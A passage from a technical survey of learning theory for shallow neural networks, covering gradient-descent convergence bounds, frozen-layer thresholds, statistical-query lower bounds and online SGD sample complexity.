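With exact averages, a training step replaces the residual H with H − J(JH). A real step first applies T_X, an average over m samples instead of the whole sphere, and then T_W, an average over m hidden neurons instead of all directions. It therefore replaces H with H − T_W(T_X H), and the proof has to show that the difference between the two steps does not break the guarantee.

T_X is computed from a finite sample, so it cannot approximate J on every function. If H is zero at all m samples, T_X H is zero while JH may not be. This matters because gradient descent reuses the same samples, so after one step the residual depends on them and T_X H is no longer an average of independent values.

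Vempala and Wilmes get around this by using the form of the residual, which is always g minus a weighted sum of the m functions φ(u·x), one for each hidden neuron. T_X therefore only has to be accurate on g and on these m functions, and the neurons are independent of the samples. Similarly, T_X H is always a weighted sum of m functions, one for each sample, so T_W only has to be accurate on these. An average of m independent values of size about 1 has an error of about 1/√m. If m is a little larger than 1/δ², all 2m + 1 approximations simultaneously have an error of at most δ with probability at least 1 − 1/m.

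These errors are multiplied by the network's weights, which change during training. Let A be the largest output weight in absolute value and B the largest residual at any sample. The real step then differs from the ideal one by at most δ(B + mA + 1). Large residuals produce large weights, which magnify the errors, and the magnified errors could increase the residuals, creating a feedback loop.

Induction over the steps bounds A and B, and therefore the error of each step. Each step raises A by at most B/m and B by at most roughly ‖g‖. The bound on B holds because no value of JH exceeds the root mean square of H, even if H is large at a few points. After i steps, B is at most of order i‖g‖ and mA is at most of order i²‖g‖. The error of a single step therefore grows no faster than δ‖g‖i², so choosing δ small enough controls it.

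It remains to track the part of the residual in the degrees of S. An ideal step multiplies its average square by at most 1 − α⁴. Vempala and Wilmes choose δ small enough that the errors cancel at most half of this reduction while the average square is at least ε. Each step then multiplies the average square by at most 1 − α⁴/2 until it falls below ε, which takes about α⁻⁴ log(‖g‖/ε) steps.

The proof shows that gradient descent shrinks the residual until the network's error is small, without assuming that a good network exists. It therefore also proves that, with high probability, some weighted sum of n^O(k) random sigmoid neurons is close to any given bounded odd polynomial of degree k.

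Andoni and colleagues argued in the opposite order, from the existence of a good network to the success of gradient descent, and the number of steps in their result grows like a power of 1/ε. Vempala and Wilmes never use the fact that the error is a convex function of the output weights, or that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, so they hoped their method would extend to training in which neither is true.

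### How large the exponent is

Vempala and Wilmes describe their network size as roughly the same as that of Andoni and colleagues. This is right if n^O(k) is the unit of comparison, but the constants in the exponents are far apart. Andoni and colleagues need about n^(2k) neurons when only the output weights change. The constant for Vempala and Wilmes follows from three choices in their proof. Leaving out logarithms and the dependence on ε and g, these are

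- steps: t ≈ α⁻⁴,
- tolerance: δ ≈ α⁴/t² ≈ α¹²,
- neurons and samples: m ≈ 1/δ² ≈ α⁻²⁴.

Since α is about n^(−k) for the sigmoid, m is of order n^(24k). The proof therefore requires on the order of 10⁴⁸ neurons to learn a linear function of 100 inputs, which has 100 coefficients.

These bounds are much looser than they need to be. An ideal step multiplies the average square of the low-degree residual by at most (1 − α²)², or about 1 − 2α², while the proof uses only 1 − α⁴. With the better factor, the same argument needs t ≈ α⁻² steps, a tolerance of α⁶ and α⁻¹² neurons. Giving the inputs length √n instead of 1 raises α from about n^(−k) to about n^(−k/2), which halves the exponent of n again.

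| Version of the bound | Neurons and samples | For n = 100, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof as written | n^(24k) | 10⁴⁸ |
| With the faster decay | n^(12k) | 10²⁴ |
| With inputs of length √n as well | n^(6k) | 10¹² |
| Sharp threshold | n^k | 100 |

The remaining factor of 6 in the exponent comes from how the proof handles errors. A step in degree k changes the residual by a proportion α² ≈ n^(−k), and the sampling error, of order 1/√m, must be smaller than that, which alone requires n^(2k) neurons. Allowing for errors that grow like t² over t ≈ n^k steps raises the number to n^(6k).

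### The sharp threshold for a frozen hidden layer

The last row of the table comes from *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, which determines the exact power of n. Inputs there have length √n, and the first result assumes unlimited data and the best possible output weights. If the number of neurons lies between n^(k+δ) and n^(k+1−δ), for some small fixed δ > 0, the network's error equals that of the best polynomial of degree at most k, up to a fraction of the target's average square that vanishes as n grows.

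The upper limit holds for nearly any activation and for every target, not just the worst case. It applies even to the best output weights, so no training algorithm can exceed it without changing the hidden-layer weights. The lower limit requires an activation with a nonzero component in every degree up to k, so it does not hold for the plain ReLU when k is 3 or more.

The counting argument from the previous section makes the threshold plausible. The high-degree parts of different neurons are nearly uncorrelated, so if one neuron captures about 1/N(n,k) of a degree-k target, m neurons together capture at most about m/N(n,k) of it. For n = 100, 20,000 neurons are enough for the 5,049 quadratic functions, but they capture at most about 12 percent of a degree-3 target.

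The same threshold applies to the number of samples. With infinitely many neurons, fixed-feature training becomes a kernel method, whose prediction is a weighted sum of functions h(x·x_i), one for each sample x_i. This sum has the same form as a network whose hidden weight vectors are the samples, so the limit on neurons is also a limit on samples. With fewer than n^(k+1−δ) samples, no method based on a rotationally symmetric kernel can learn anything above degree k. This includes very wide networks of any depth whose weights stay close to their starting values.

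Kernel ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large coefficients, reaches the limit. With slightly more than n^k log n samples, it learns every degree up to k, even with noisy labels and a penalty close to zero.

The effect is visible in simulations with n between 20 and 100. Networks with frozen neurons and a shifted ReLU, max(t − 0.5, 0), were fitted by least squares to a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. They did no better than a constant prediction. Linearised training of the hidden weights learned the quadratic but failed on a cubic target. This gives each neuron n adjustable weights instead of one, so the same number of neurons reaches one degree higher, but there is no gain per adjustable weight.

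Real networks have limited numbers of both neurons and samples. In *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved that the smaller of the two numbers determines which components are learned, as the earlier paper had conjectured. If it lies between n^(k+δ) and n^(k+1−δ), ridge regression on random neurons learns the components up to degree k and no others. Once the neurons clearly outnumber the samples, adding more neurons neither helps nor hurts. The proof requires one number to exceed the other by a factor of a small power of n, and the error can be larger when the two are proportional. Vempala and Wilmes set them equal, but their argument does not depend on this choice.

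The theorem of Mei and colleagues also covers a penalty of zero. When neurons outnumber samples, gradient descent approaches the zero-penalty solution if it starts from zero output weights and runs indefinitely. About n^k neurons and samples, times a small power of n, are therefore enough for gradient descent too.

Neither theorem fully replaces the one by Vempala and Wilmes. The sharp results hold in the limit of large n, with an error that vanishes at an unstated rate, and they do not count training steps. Vempala and Wilmes's theorem gives explicit formulas for the network size and number of steps at any required accuracy, but the network it requires is extremely large.

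### How fast the error falls beyond the threshold

Recent work studies how quickly the error shrinks once there are more than enough samples. Suppose there are M samples with noisy labels. A general polynomial of degree k has about n^k coefficients, and estimating each one adds an error of order 1/M, for a total of order n^k/M. Up to constants, this is the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve over such polynomials. Earlier guarantees for trained networks had the slower rate √(n^k/M).

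*Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning* proves the rate n^k/M for a network with a frozen random hidden layer. The network's activation is a sum of Gegenbauer polynomials, one for each degree up to L, with adjustable weights. A single gradient step on these weights identifies the degrees present in the target. Gradient descent then uses only those degrees to train the output weights for about M/n^k steps.

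Two assumptions in the theorem mean that the selection step needs at least on the order of n^(3k) samples. The first is that every coefficient of the target, up to degree k, exceeds a minimum size, which excludes even x₁, since its coefficient on x₂ is zero. The second bounds the sum of the squared coefficients, weighted by N(n,j) in degree j. About n^k coefficients share that bound, so the minimum size has to be small, and the smaller it is, the more samples the selection needs. The paper's headline figure of n^k/ε samples for an error ε therefore applies only when ε is below about n^(−2k).

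Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, obtain nearly the same rate while training the hidden weights of a ReLU network. They add on/off features to the network to restore the odd degrees that a ReLU without bias terms misses. At each step they project the training errors onto the leading directions of the kernel matrix, using as many directions as there are harmonics up to degree k. If the degree is known, the error is at most of order n^k/M, times a logarithmic factor in the failure probability, provided M is at least about n^(2k). If the degree is unknown, their procedure for finding it requires more than n^(3k) samples.

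These papers have brought the number of samples close to what is necessary, but not the number of neurons. The frozen-layer theorem requires a width of about M⁴/n^(2k), or n^(10k) when M = n^(3k). Yang and Li need (M/n^k)^12.5 · n^2.5 neurons, which is n^(12.5k + 2.5) at their smallest sample size.

The condition M ≥ n^(2k) is stricter than the threshold of n^k because the two concern targets of different sizes. The threshold applies to targets whose degree-k part keeps a constant size as n grows, whereas the weighted bound on the coefficients forces that part to have an average square of at most about n^(−k). When the part is that small, predicting zero for it adds an error of only n^(−k). Estimating it adds an error of n^k/M, so it is worth learning only if M exceeds n^(2k).

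*Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* gives a general formula for this trade-off in kernel methods, including gradient descent with an infinitely wide frozen layer. If the degree-k part of the target has an average square of about n^(−sk), where s measures the target's smoothness, then learning degree k is worthwhile once M reaches about n^((1+s)k). Setting s = 0 yields the sharp threshold of n^k, and s = 1 yields Yang and Li's n^(2k).

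The formula also shows when to stop training. For example, when s = 1 and M = n^1.5, the linear part has an average square of about 1/n, but estimating it would add an error of n/M = n^(−0.5), which is larger. Gradient descent that stops after n^0.75 steps has an error of order 1/n, the best possible. If it continues until it fits every noisy label, the error rises to order n^(−0.5). For n = 10,000, these errors are 0.0001 and 0.01, up to constants.

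For rougher targets, with any s between 0 and 0.5 and the same number of samples, the error stays at the best possible order throughout the extra training, up to a perfect fit of the training data.

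## Statistical queries and the lower bound

The threshold of n^k neurons and samples applies to networks with a frozen hidden layer and to rotationally symmetric kernel methods, but another kind of algorithm might learn degree-k targets more efficiently. To rule that out, Vempala and Wilmes needed a class of algorithms that includes gradient descent on any architecture but is narrow enough to prove lower bounds for. They used the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993 as a way to design learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels.

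### Learning from averages alone

In Kearns's model, a learner receives estimates of averages over the data distribution instead of individual examples. It chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. An idealised source of answers, the oracle STAT(τ), returns a number within τ of the average of q over the distribution. For instance, the query q(x, y) = x₁y measures how strongly the label correlates with the first coordinate. The oracle may return any number in the permitted range, so a lower bound can assume the least helpful one. An algorithm's complexity is measured by how many queries it makes and how small τ must be, ignoring computation between queries.

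Averaging q over about 1/τ² random examples gives a valid answer with high probability, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, presents Kearns's argument that statistical-query algorithms still work when labels are noisy. If random errors flip each ±1 label with probability η, the average of y·h(x) is multiplied by 1 − 2η for every function h, and the learner can correct for this by dividing by the same factor. With η = 0.25 the factor is 0.5, and the learner needs about four times as many examples.

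The rule of 1/τ² examples is wasteful for rare events. If a query equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, then 10,000 examples estimate its average to within about 0.0001, while STAT(0.01) permits an error a hundred times as large. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, therefore defined a second oracle, VSTAT(t), for queries with values between 0 and 1. If the true average is p, it returns a number v with

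|v − p| ≤ max(1/t, √(p(1−p)/t)).

The square root is the standard deviation of the average of t independent yes-or-no outcomes, each "yes" with probability p, so t acts as a sample size. With t = 10,000, the permitted error is 0.005 when p = 1/2 and 0.0001 when p = 0.0001. A real algorithm can reuse the same examples for many queries, so t limits the accuracy of each answer rather than measuring the total amount of data.

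Feldman and colleagues list many methods that need only such averages, including principal component analysis, simulated annealing, k-means and the usual ways of training neural networks. In 2012 the only algorithm they knew of that provably has no statistical-query version was Gaussian elimination over a finite field. Lower bounds in this model are unconditional, meaning they do not rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but they apply only to algorithms that work through averages.

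### The gradient as a query

Let f be the current network, with any number of layers, and let w be any one of its weights. The slope of the mean squared error with respect to w is

2 × the average of f(x) · ∂f/∂w − 2 × the average of g(x) · ∂f/∂w.

The first average contains no labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without queries. The second is a correlational query, a request for the average of the label times a function h(x) of the input, with h = ∂f/∂w. For an output weight b_u, h is φ(u·x). One training step of a network with a million weights therefore amounts to a million correlational queries.

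In *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) use this split to turn any lower bound for correlational queries into one for gradient descent on the squared error, for any architecture. Other losses can need more than correlational queries. For example, the gradient of the absolute error |f(x) − y| contains the sign of f(x) − y, which is not a multiple of the label. The random errors of real training may also differ from the oracle's. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a lower bound for statistical queries does not automatically cover stochastic gradient descent on small batches, because individual examples can carry information that averages lack.

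When every label is +1 or −1 and the input distribution is known, correlational queries are as good as any others. Since y takes only two values,

q(x, y) = ½[q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)] + ½ y [q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)].

The first bracket does not involve the label, and the rest is a correlational query. Reyzin credits this observation to Bshouty and Feldman. The observation does not hold for real-valued labels, which is an important limitation.

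### Hidden parities

Parities are the oldest example of a class that statistical queries cannot learn. The inputs are uniformly random strings of n values ±1, and the target is the product of the coordinates in an unknown subset T. There are 2^n parities, and any two different ones are uncorrelated.

Suppose the learner makes a correlational query h whose average square is at most 1. The parities are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of functions on these strings, and the true answer is the coordinate of h along the parity on T. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of all 2^n coordinates add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of the coordinates can be larger than τ in absolute value. For every other subset, 0 is a valid answer, so an oracle that returns 0 whenever that is valid excludes at most 1/τ² subsets per query. The learner therefore needs about 2^n · τ² queries. With n = 100 and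 τ = 0.001, each query excludes at most a million of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates.

Yet the same target is easy to find from raw examples. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, the product becomes a sum modulo 2, so each example gives one linear equation in 100 unknown bits. Slightly more than 100 examples usually determine T, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly. The method needs exact labels. If random errors flip a constant fraction of the labels, the best algorithm that Reyzin describes takes time 2^O(n/log n).

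There are C(n,k) parities of exactly k coordinates, and each is a degree-k polynomial. By the same counting argument, learning an unknown one takes at least C(n,k) · τ² queries, which grows like n^k when τ is fixed. Vempala and Wilmes wanted a similar result for real-valued polynomials on the sphere.

### Exact real-valued labels give too much away

The unrestricted model is useless for that purpose. Vempala and Wilmes proved that if any two functions in a finite class C differ at almost every input, a learner can identify the target with about log|C| queries of constant tolerance.

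The learner can use the label to identify the target function. It gives each function f in the class a different number v_f, with the numbers spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and sets q(x, y) = v_f whenever y = f(x). This definition is consistent because at almost every x the functions all have different values. If the target is f, then q equals v_f on almost every example, so its average is v_f. An answer with tolerance τ leaves only the functions whose numbers lie in an interval of length 2τ. The learner then renumbers the remaining functions evenly from 0 to 1 and repeats the query with the new numbers. With 1,024 functions and a tolerance of 1/8, five queries cut the candidates to 256, 64, 16, 4 and finally 1.

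Any finite class of polynomials on the sphere meets the condition, since two different polynomials agree only on a set of area zero. A lower bound for polynomials must therefore limit what a query can do with the label. The coding query is highly artificial anyway. It can jump from 0.1 to 0.9 when the label changes in its tenth decimal place, and no computation with finite precision could carry it out. Vempala and Wilmes consider three kinds of better-behaved query, each of which is enough to estimate the gradient of the squared error:

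- Correlational queries. The learner chooses a function h(x) with values between 0 and 1, and the oracle approximates the average of g(x)h(x).
- Lipschitz queries. The learner may choose any q(x, y) with values between 0 and 1, where y is now the label divided by the largest absolute value of g. For each fixed x, a change in y may change q by at most λ times as much. Vempala and Wilmes divide by the largest value because otherwise λ would mean something different for a target ten times as large.
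- Noisy one-bit queries. The learner chooses a function with values 0 and 1. The oracle draws one random example, divides its label by the largest value of g, adds Gaussian noise of variance 1/λ², and returns the value of the function. It always answers honestly.

The noise in the one-bit model has the same effect as the Lipschitz condition. Averaging any query over Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/λ gives a function of the label whose slope is at most λ/2, so small changes in the label barely change its value.

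### Polynomials in a hidden direction

For a unit vector u, let

f_u(x) = √N(n,k) · P_k(u·x),

where P_k is the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree k. The square root gives f_u an average square of 1. When k = 3 and n is large, f_u is close to (z³ − 3z)/√6 with z = √n (u·x), so it is a cubic curve along one direction and constant in all the others. The learner knows the curve and has to find the direction.

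The Funk–Hecke theorem gives the correlation between two of these targets. With P_k as the activation, the multiplier α_k equals the average square of P_k(u·x), which is 1/N(n,k). Averaging P_k(u·x)P_k(v·x) over x therefore gives P_k(u·v)/N(n,k), so the correlation of f_u and f_v is P_k(u·v). For random directions, its typical size is 1/√N(n,k), or about √(k!) · n^(−k/2). With n = 10,000 and k = 3, N(n,k) is about 1.67 × 10¹¹ and the typical correlation is near 1/408,000. It is this small because two random directions in 10,000 dimensions have u·v of about 0.01, and the cubic P_3 maps values of that size to a few millionths.

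The theorem also gives the answer to every correlational query. If h_k is the degree-k component of h, the average of f_u(x)h(x) is

h_k(u)/√N(n,k).

Since h_k has an average square of at most 1, the squared answer, averaged over all directions u, is at most 1/N(n,k). At most a fraction 1/(N(n,k)τ²) of the directions can then give an answer larger than τ in size. As with parities, an oracle that returns 0 whenever it can forces the learner to make at least about N(n,k) · τ² queries. If each answer is as accurate as an average over t examples, then τ is about 1/√t, and

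number of queries × t ≥ N(n,k), up to a constant.

When n = 10,000, k = 3 and t = 136,000, the error in each answer is about 0.0027, more than a thousand times the size of a typical answer. Each query rules out at most one in every 1.2 million directions.

### Statistical dimension

That calculation depends on the symmetry of the sphere. Vempala and Wilmes use a more general method, which needs only the correlations between pairs of targets. Goel and colleagues give a short proof of its main step, adapted from Balázs Szörényi.

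Suppose again that the oracle returns 0 whenever it can, and let S be the set of targets that a query h excludes because the true answer is above τ. The true answers for the targets in S add up to more than |S|τ. This total is also the average of h times the sum of the functions in S. Since h has an average square of at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the total is at most the root mean square of the sum of the functions. The average square of that sum is |S|² times the average correlation among the functions in S, so this average correlation must exceed τ². A single query can therefore exclude many targets only if they resemble each other.

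The statistical dimension of a class at level γ is the largest d such that every subset containing at least 1/d of the class has an average correlation of at most γ. (The average includes each function's correlation with itself, which is 1.) If τ² = γ, a query excludes less than 1/d of the class through answers above τ and less than 1/d through answers below −τ, so the learner needs at least d/2 queries.

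The statistical dimension grows with the class. If different functions have correlations of at most γ, the average correlation within a subset S is at most γ + 1/|S|, which is at most 2γ once S has at least 1/γ members. The statistical dimension at level 2γ is therefore at least γ|C|, so for fixed γ, doubling the number of targets doubles the lower bound on the number of queries.

In terms of the VSTAT oracle, the rule in Vempala and Wilmes's paper is that correlational queries with t = 1/(3γ) examples' worth of accuracy are not enough unless the learner makes a number of queries proportional to d. Putting in the typical correlation for n = 10,000 gives these values:

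| Degree k | Typical correlation γ | 1/(3γ) | N(10,000, k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/100 | 33 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1/7,071 | 2,357 | 50 million |
| 3 | 1/408,000 | 136,000 | 167 billion |

For a finite class, the proof has to bound the largest correlation, which is greater than the typical one. Among d random directions, the largest |u·v| is of order √(log d / n), so the correlations are at most of order (log d / n)^(k/2). This is n^(−k/2) up to logarithms when d is a fixed power of n. The logarithms still matter. Among 10¹² random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the closest pair has u·v of about 0.1 and a cubic correlation of about 1/1,000. A bound based on this pair covers only queries about as accurate as an average over 300 examples.

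### The theorem

Vempala and Wilmes's lower bound holds for every degree k, every λ > 0 and every ε > 0, once n is large enough. For any number d below exp(n^(1/2−ε)), there is a class of d polynomials of degree k with the following property. Suppose a learner, possibly randomised, reaches an error below a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2. (The constant has to be below 1, the error of always predicting zero.) Then it needs

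1. at least of order d queries, if they are correlational queries to VSTAT(n^Ω(k));
2. at least of order d queries, if they are λ-Lipschitz queries to VSTAT(n^Ω(k)/λ);
3. at least n^Ω(k)/λ queries, if they are one-bit queries with Gaussian noise of variance 1/λ² and d = n^Ω(k).

Since d can be larger than any fixed power of n, polynomially many correlational queries are not enough unless the answers are more accurate than n^Ω(k) examples would make them. The constant in that exponent is smaller when the class is very large. When log d is close to √n, the correlations are only guaranteed to be below about n^(−k/4).

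The one-bit bound follows from the Lipschitz bound. Feldman and colleagues proved that an algorithm that uses r honest one-bit answers can be replaced by one that makes r queries to VSTAT with t of order r. If r were much smaller than n^Ω(k)/λ, the replacement would contradict the Lipschitz bound.

The correlational bound is the most informative of the three. The other two depend heavily on dividing the target by its largest value, which for f_u is √N(n,k). With n = 10,000 and k = 3, this division shrinks a typical label from 1 to about 1/408,000. Replacing that label by 0 changes the average of a λ-Lipschitz query by at most λ/408,000, and VSTAT(t) permits an error this large whenever t is at most 408,000/λ. An oracle can then answer every query as though all labels were zero, so no number of queries will help the learner.

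The one-bit model has the same weakness. With λ = 1, the noise is about 400,000 times as large as the typical label. Even a method that could inspect every noisy example in full would need on the order of N(n,k) examples, about 170 billion, to tell the target from pure noise. For a learner that measures labels on their natural scale, λ is about √N(n,k), and both bounds become trivial. Goel and colleagues also noted that these polynomials usually take very small values.

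### How tight the match is

The guarantee for gradient descent and the lower bound both have the form n^Θ(k), and Vempala and Wilmes conclude that for their agnostic learning problem "GD is as good as it gets". The constants hidden in the exponents are very different:

| Quantity | Power of n | For n = 10,000, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and samples that the convergence proof requires | 24k | 10²⁸⁸ |
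| Threshold for a frozen hidden layer | k | about 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Accuracy up to which the 1/(3γ) rule applies | k/2 | 136,000 |

The 24k comes from loose error estimates in the convergence proof, and later work replaced it with k. The gap between k and k/2 is also partly an artefact of the analysis, at least for correlational queries. For these, the direct calculation for f_u showed that the number of queries times t is at least about N(n,k), which has exponent k.

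The bound can be strengthened because, for a degree-k polynomial on the sphere with average square 1, the fraction of the sphere where it exceeds s falls like e^(−c·s^(2/k)) for some constant c > 0. The answer to a query is h_k(u)/√N(n,k), so only a tiny fraction of directions give an answer larger than the oracle's error. If the oracle's errors are worst-case, a polynomial number of correlational queries is therefore useless until t is within logarithmic factors of N(n,k). By this measure, the lower bound matches the frozen-layer threshold.

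However, the gradient descent guarantee and the statistical-query lower bound concern different learning problems. The guarantee covers every target with a good degree-k approximation, and a general degree-k target has N(n,k) free coefficients. With fewer than N(n,k) examples, some nonzero harmonic of degree k is zero at every input in the sample, because there are more unknown coefficients than equations. Adding this harmonic to the target changes no label in the sample, so no algorithm can tell the two targets apart, whatever its queries or running time. The n^k sample requirement in this problem is therefore information-theoretic and follows without any theory of statistical queries. Fixed-feature training at the sharp threshold uses nearly the smallest possible amount of data.

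The class of f_u has n^k possible directions u, or 10¹² when n = 10,000 and k = 3, so identifying one takes about 40 bits. A few dozen examples are enough to find the right one, in line with the order k log n that Vempala and Wilmes give. With exact labels, a single example would do, since the polynomials all differ at almost every input. The obstacle is computational, because an exhaustive search has to compare the labels with all 10¹² candidates.

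The claim "as good as it gets" therefore holds for general polynomials of degree k, provided the sharp threshold replaces the one in the original proof. For the hidden-direction class, it holds for learners that rely on correlational queries but not for all efficient algorithms, since some find u far more efficiently by applying a nonlinear function to the label.

### Polynomial regression and the agnostic problem

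A later result comes closer to the agnostic setting that Vempala and Wilmes had in mind. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, the labels are arbitrary, and the learner competes with a class of functions, such as all single ReLU neurons max(w·x + θ, 0). If the best function in the class has a root-mean-square error of OPT, the learner must reach OPT + ε. Polynomial regression fits the best polynomial of degree D and takes n^O(D) time and samples. It succeeds if every function in the class is within ε of some polynomial of degree D.

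Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*, proved that correlational queries cannot do much better. Let D be the smallest degree at which polynomials come within ε of a function f of a few variables, and suppose the class contains every copy of f obtained by placing those variables along other perpendicular directions. Then any correlational algorithm needs either a tolerance of at most n^(−Ω(D)) or at least 2^(n^Ω(1)) queries. The result requires ε to be at least a certain small negative power of n.

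The lower bound comes from labels that hide f. If no polynomial of degree below D comes close to f, some function of the same few variables is uncorrelated with all those polynomials but still correlates noticeably with f. One example is the remainder of f after subtracting its best approximation of degree below D. The construction uses this remainder as the label and places its variables along hidden directions. A successful learner must detect the correlation with f, but the labels have no components of degree below D from which to find the directions. The signal in a correlational query is therefore as weak as for a hidden polynomial of degree D.

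The lower bound depends on allowing arbitrary labels. If the labels come from a single ReLU neuron max(w·x, 0) with a unit weight vector and no noise, the average of the label times x_i is w_i/2, so a learner can recover the weights with n correlational queries of modest accuracy.

The required degree D is of order ε^(−4/3) for the ReLU class and log²(1/ε) for sigmoids. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 gives a degree of about 464 for ReLUs and 21 for sigmoids, so competing with the best single ReLU to high accuracy is extremely hard for any correlational algorithm. Since gradient descent on a wide enough network nearly matches the best polynomial of a given degree, it is optimal for this problem among correlational algorithms, up to the constant in the exponent. This conclusion holds only if the activation reaches all the degrees involved and the guarantee carries over from the sphere to Gaussian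 inputs.

General statistical queries might do better. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a lower bound for them in which the degree is the one needed to approximate f in average absolute error, which can be smaller. For ReLUs it is of order 1/ε, or 100 instead of 464 at ε = 0.01. For ±1 labels, polynomial regression that minimises the average absolute error matches the lower bound, so it is essentially optimal among all statistical-query algorithms. For the task of competing with the best halfspace (a function that is +1 on one side of a plane and −1 on the other), the upper and lower bounds are both n^Θ(1/ε²).

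### Targets that are small networks

The agnostic bounds use labels designed to mislead the learner, but exact labels from a small network can also be hard to learn from. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Lipschitz queries, showed this with a target that sums an unknown subset of about half the coordinates and applies a wave of period 4/s to the sum. A network of about s√n sigmoid neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, can produce this wave, where s sets how steep the sigmoids are.

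Two such targets with different subsets are almost uncorrelated. Once the shared coordinates are fixed, the remaining parts of the two sums are independent. Each remainder still spreads over many periods when s√n is large, so the average of each wave hardly depends on the shared coordinates. Song and colleagues deduced that a learner using λ-Lipschitz queries to VSTAT(t), with t of order s²n, needs at least 2^Ω(n)/(λs²) queries. The result holds for Gaussian inputs, for coordinates uniform on an interval, and for many other distributions.

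They also trained networks with one, two and four hidden layers on 50,000 examples of these waves, with n = 50, 100 and 200. When s√n was above about 5, none of their settings gave a lower test error than a constant prediction. For Gaussian inputs, this threshold is roughly where the standard deviation of the sum reaches one period of the wave.

The result covers queries about as precise as estimates from s²n examples, so it does not rule out that gradient descent succeeds with much larger batches. It also requires the sigmoids' biases to grow with the dimension.

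Goel and colleagues removed both limitations for correlational queries. Their inputs are Gaussian, and each target is a network that depends on an unknown set of k coordinates. The network has one hidden neuron for each of the 2^k patterns of signs on those coordinates. Each neuron's weight vector is its sign pattern divided by √k, and its output weight is the product of the signs. The hidden weight vectors therefore all have length 1, and the neurons have no biases.

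Flipping the sign of any coordinate in a target's set flips the sign of its output. If two targets use different sets, some coordinate belongs to only one of them, and flipping it changes the sign of their product, so their correlation is zero. There are C(n,k) such targets, and learning them takes n^Ω(k) correlational queries even with a tolerance of n^(−Θ(k)). The target network has m = 2^k hidden neurons, so this is n^Ω(log m) queries. If k is about log n, it has polynomially many neurons, but gradient descent on the squared error needs more than polynomial time to learn it, whatever network it trains.

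Goel and colleagues proved a broader lower bound for classification, where the network's output determines the probability that a label is +1 rather than −1. In this setting, every statistical query reduces to a correlational query and a query that does not involve the label, so the bound covers all statistical-query algorithms and every loss function.

In one of their experiments, the target had n = 14 inputs and 128 tanh neurons, and they trained a network of 640 tanh neurons on 6,000 examples. The training error fell almost to zero while the test error stayed high.

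## When the hidden layer is trained

A frozen hidden layer needs about n^k neurons and samples because it has to cover all N(n,k) harmonics of degree k, regardless of which ones the target uses. If training also changes the hidden weights, neurons can turn towards the directions the target depends on, and far fewer samples may be enough. The number needed depends on how clearly the first gradients point in those directions.

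### The signal at the start of training

A single-index target has the form σ(v·x), where the learner does not know the unit vector v. In this section the inputs are standard Gaussian, so their length is about √n, and k is the target's information exponent, the lowest degree above zero at which the target has a nonzero component. The functions z and max(z, 0) have information exponent 1, z² and |z| have 2, and z³ − 3z has 3. The cube z³ has information exponent 1 because z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z.

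Consider one neuron with a unit weight vector u and, for simplicity, the same curve σ as its activation. Its overlap with the hidden direction is a = u·v. The average of the label times the neuron's output is

s₀² + s_k² a^k + terms with higher powers of a,

where s_j² is the strength of σ in degree j. Gradient descent turns u so as to raise this average, and the push towards v is proportional to the derivative of a^k, so it has size about a^(k−1). A random unit vector has an overlap of about 1/√n with v, which makes the initial push about n^(−(k−1)/2). For n = 100, that is 1 when k = 1, 0.01 when k = 3 and 0.0001 when k = 5.

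The gradient from a single example is a multiple of the input x, so its length is about √n, and nearly all of it is noise. Chen, Wu and others turn this into a sample count in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026). The squared ratio of signal to noise in one example is

n^(−(k−1)) / n = n^(−k).

Averaging over a batch of s examples raises it to s·n^(−k). The square root of this number is the overlap of the averaged gradient with v. A random vector already has an overlap of 1/√n, so the gradient is useful only if s·n^(−k) exceeds 1/n, which requires

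s ≥ n^(k−1).

With n = 100 and k = 3, the signal is 0.01 and the noise has length 10, so their ratio is 0.001. A batch of 10,000 examples raises the ratio to 0.1, which is the overlap of a random vector.

### Online gradient descent

Online stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses each example once, for a single small step. At the best learning rate, the overlap a grows by about a^(2k−3)/n per example. A neuron whose overlap starts at 1/√n needs on the order of n examples to reach a constant overlap when k = 1, n log n when k = 2, and n^(k−1) when k is 3 or more.

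Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the information exponent in this form and proved these rates in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. Increasing the number of examples by a logarithmic factor brings the overlap to 1. With far fewer examples and a suitably small step size, the overlap stays near zero throughout training.

Once the overlap is a constant such as 0.5, the rest of training needs only order n examples, whatever the information exponent k. For k ≥ 2, the initial search therefore uses nearly all the data. In simulations with n = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for the target z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and most of each run passed before the overlap became noticeable. When the neuron started at an overlap of 0.5, it learned either target quickly. Subtracting 3z from the target z³ raises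 the number of examples needed from about n to about n².

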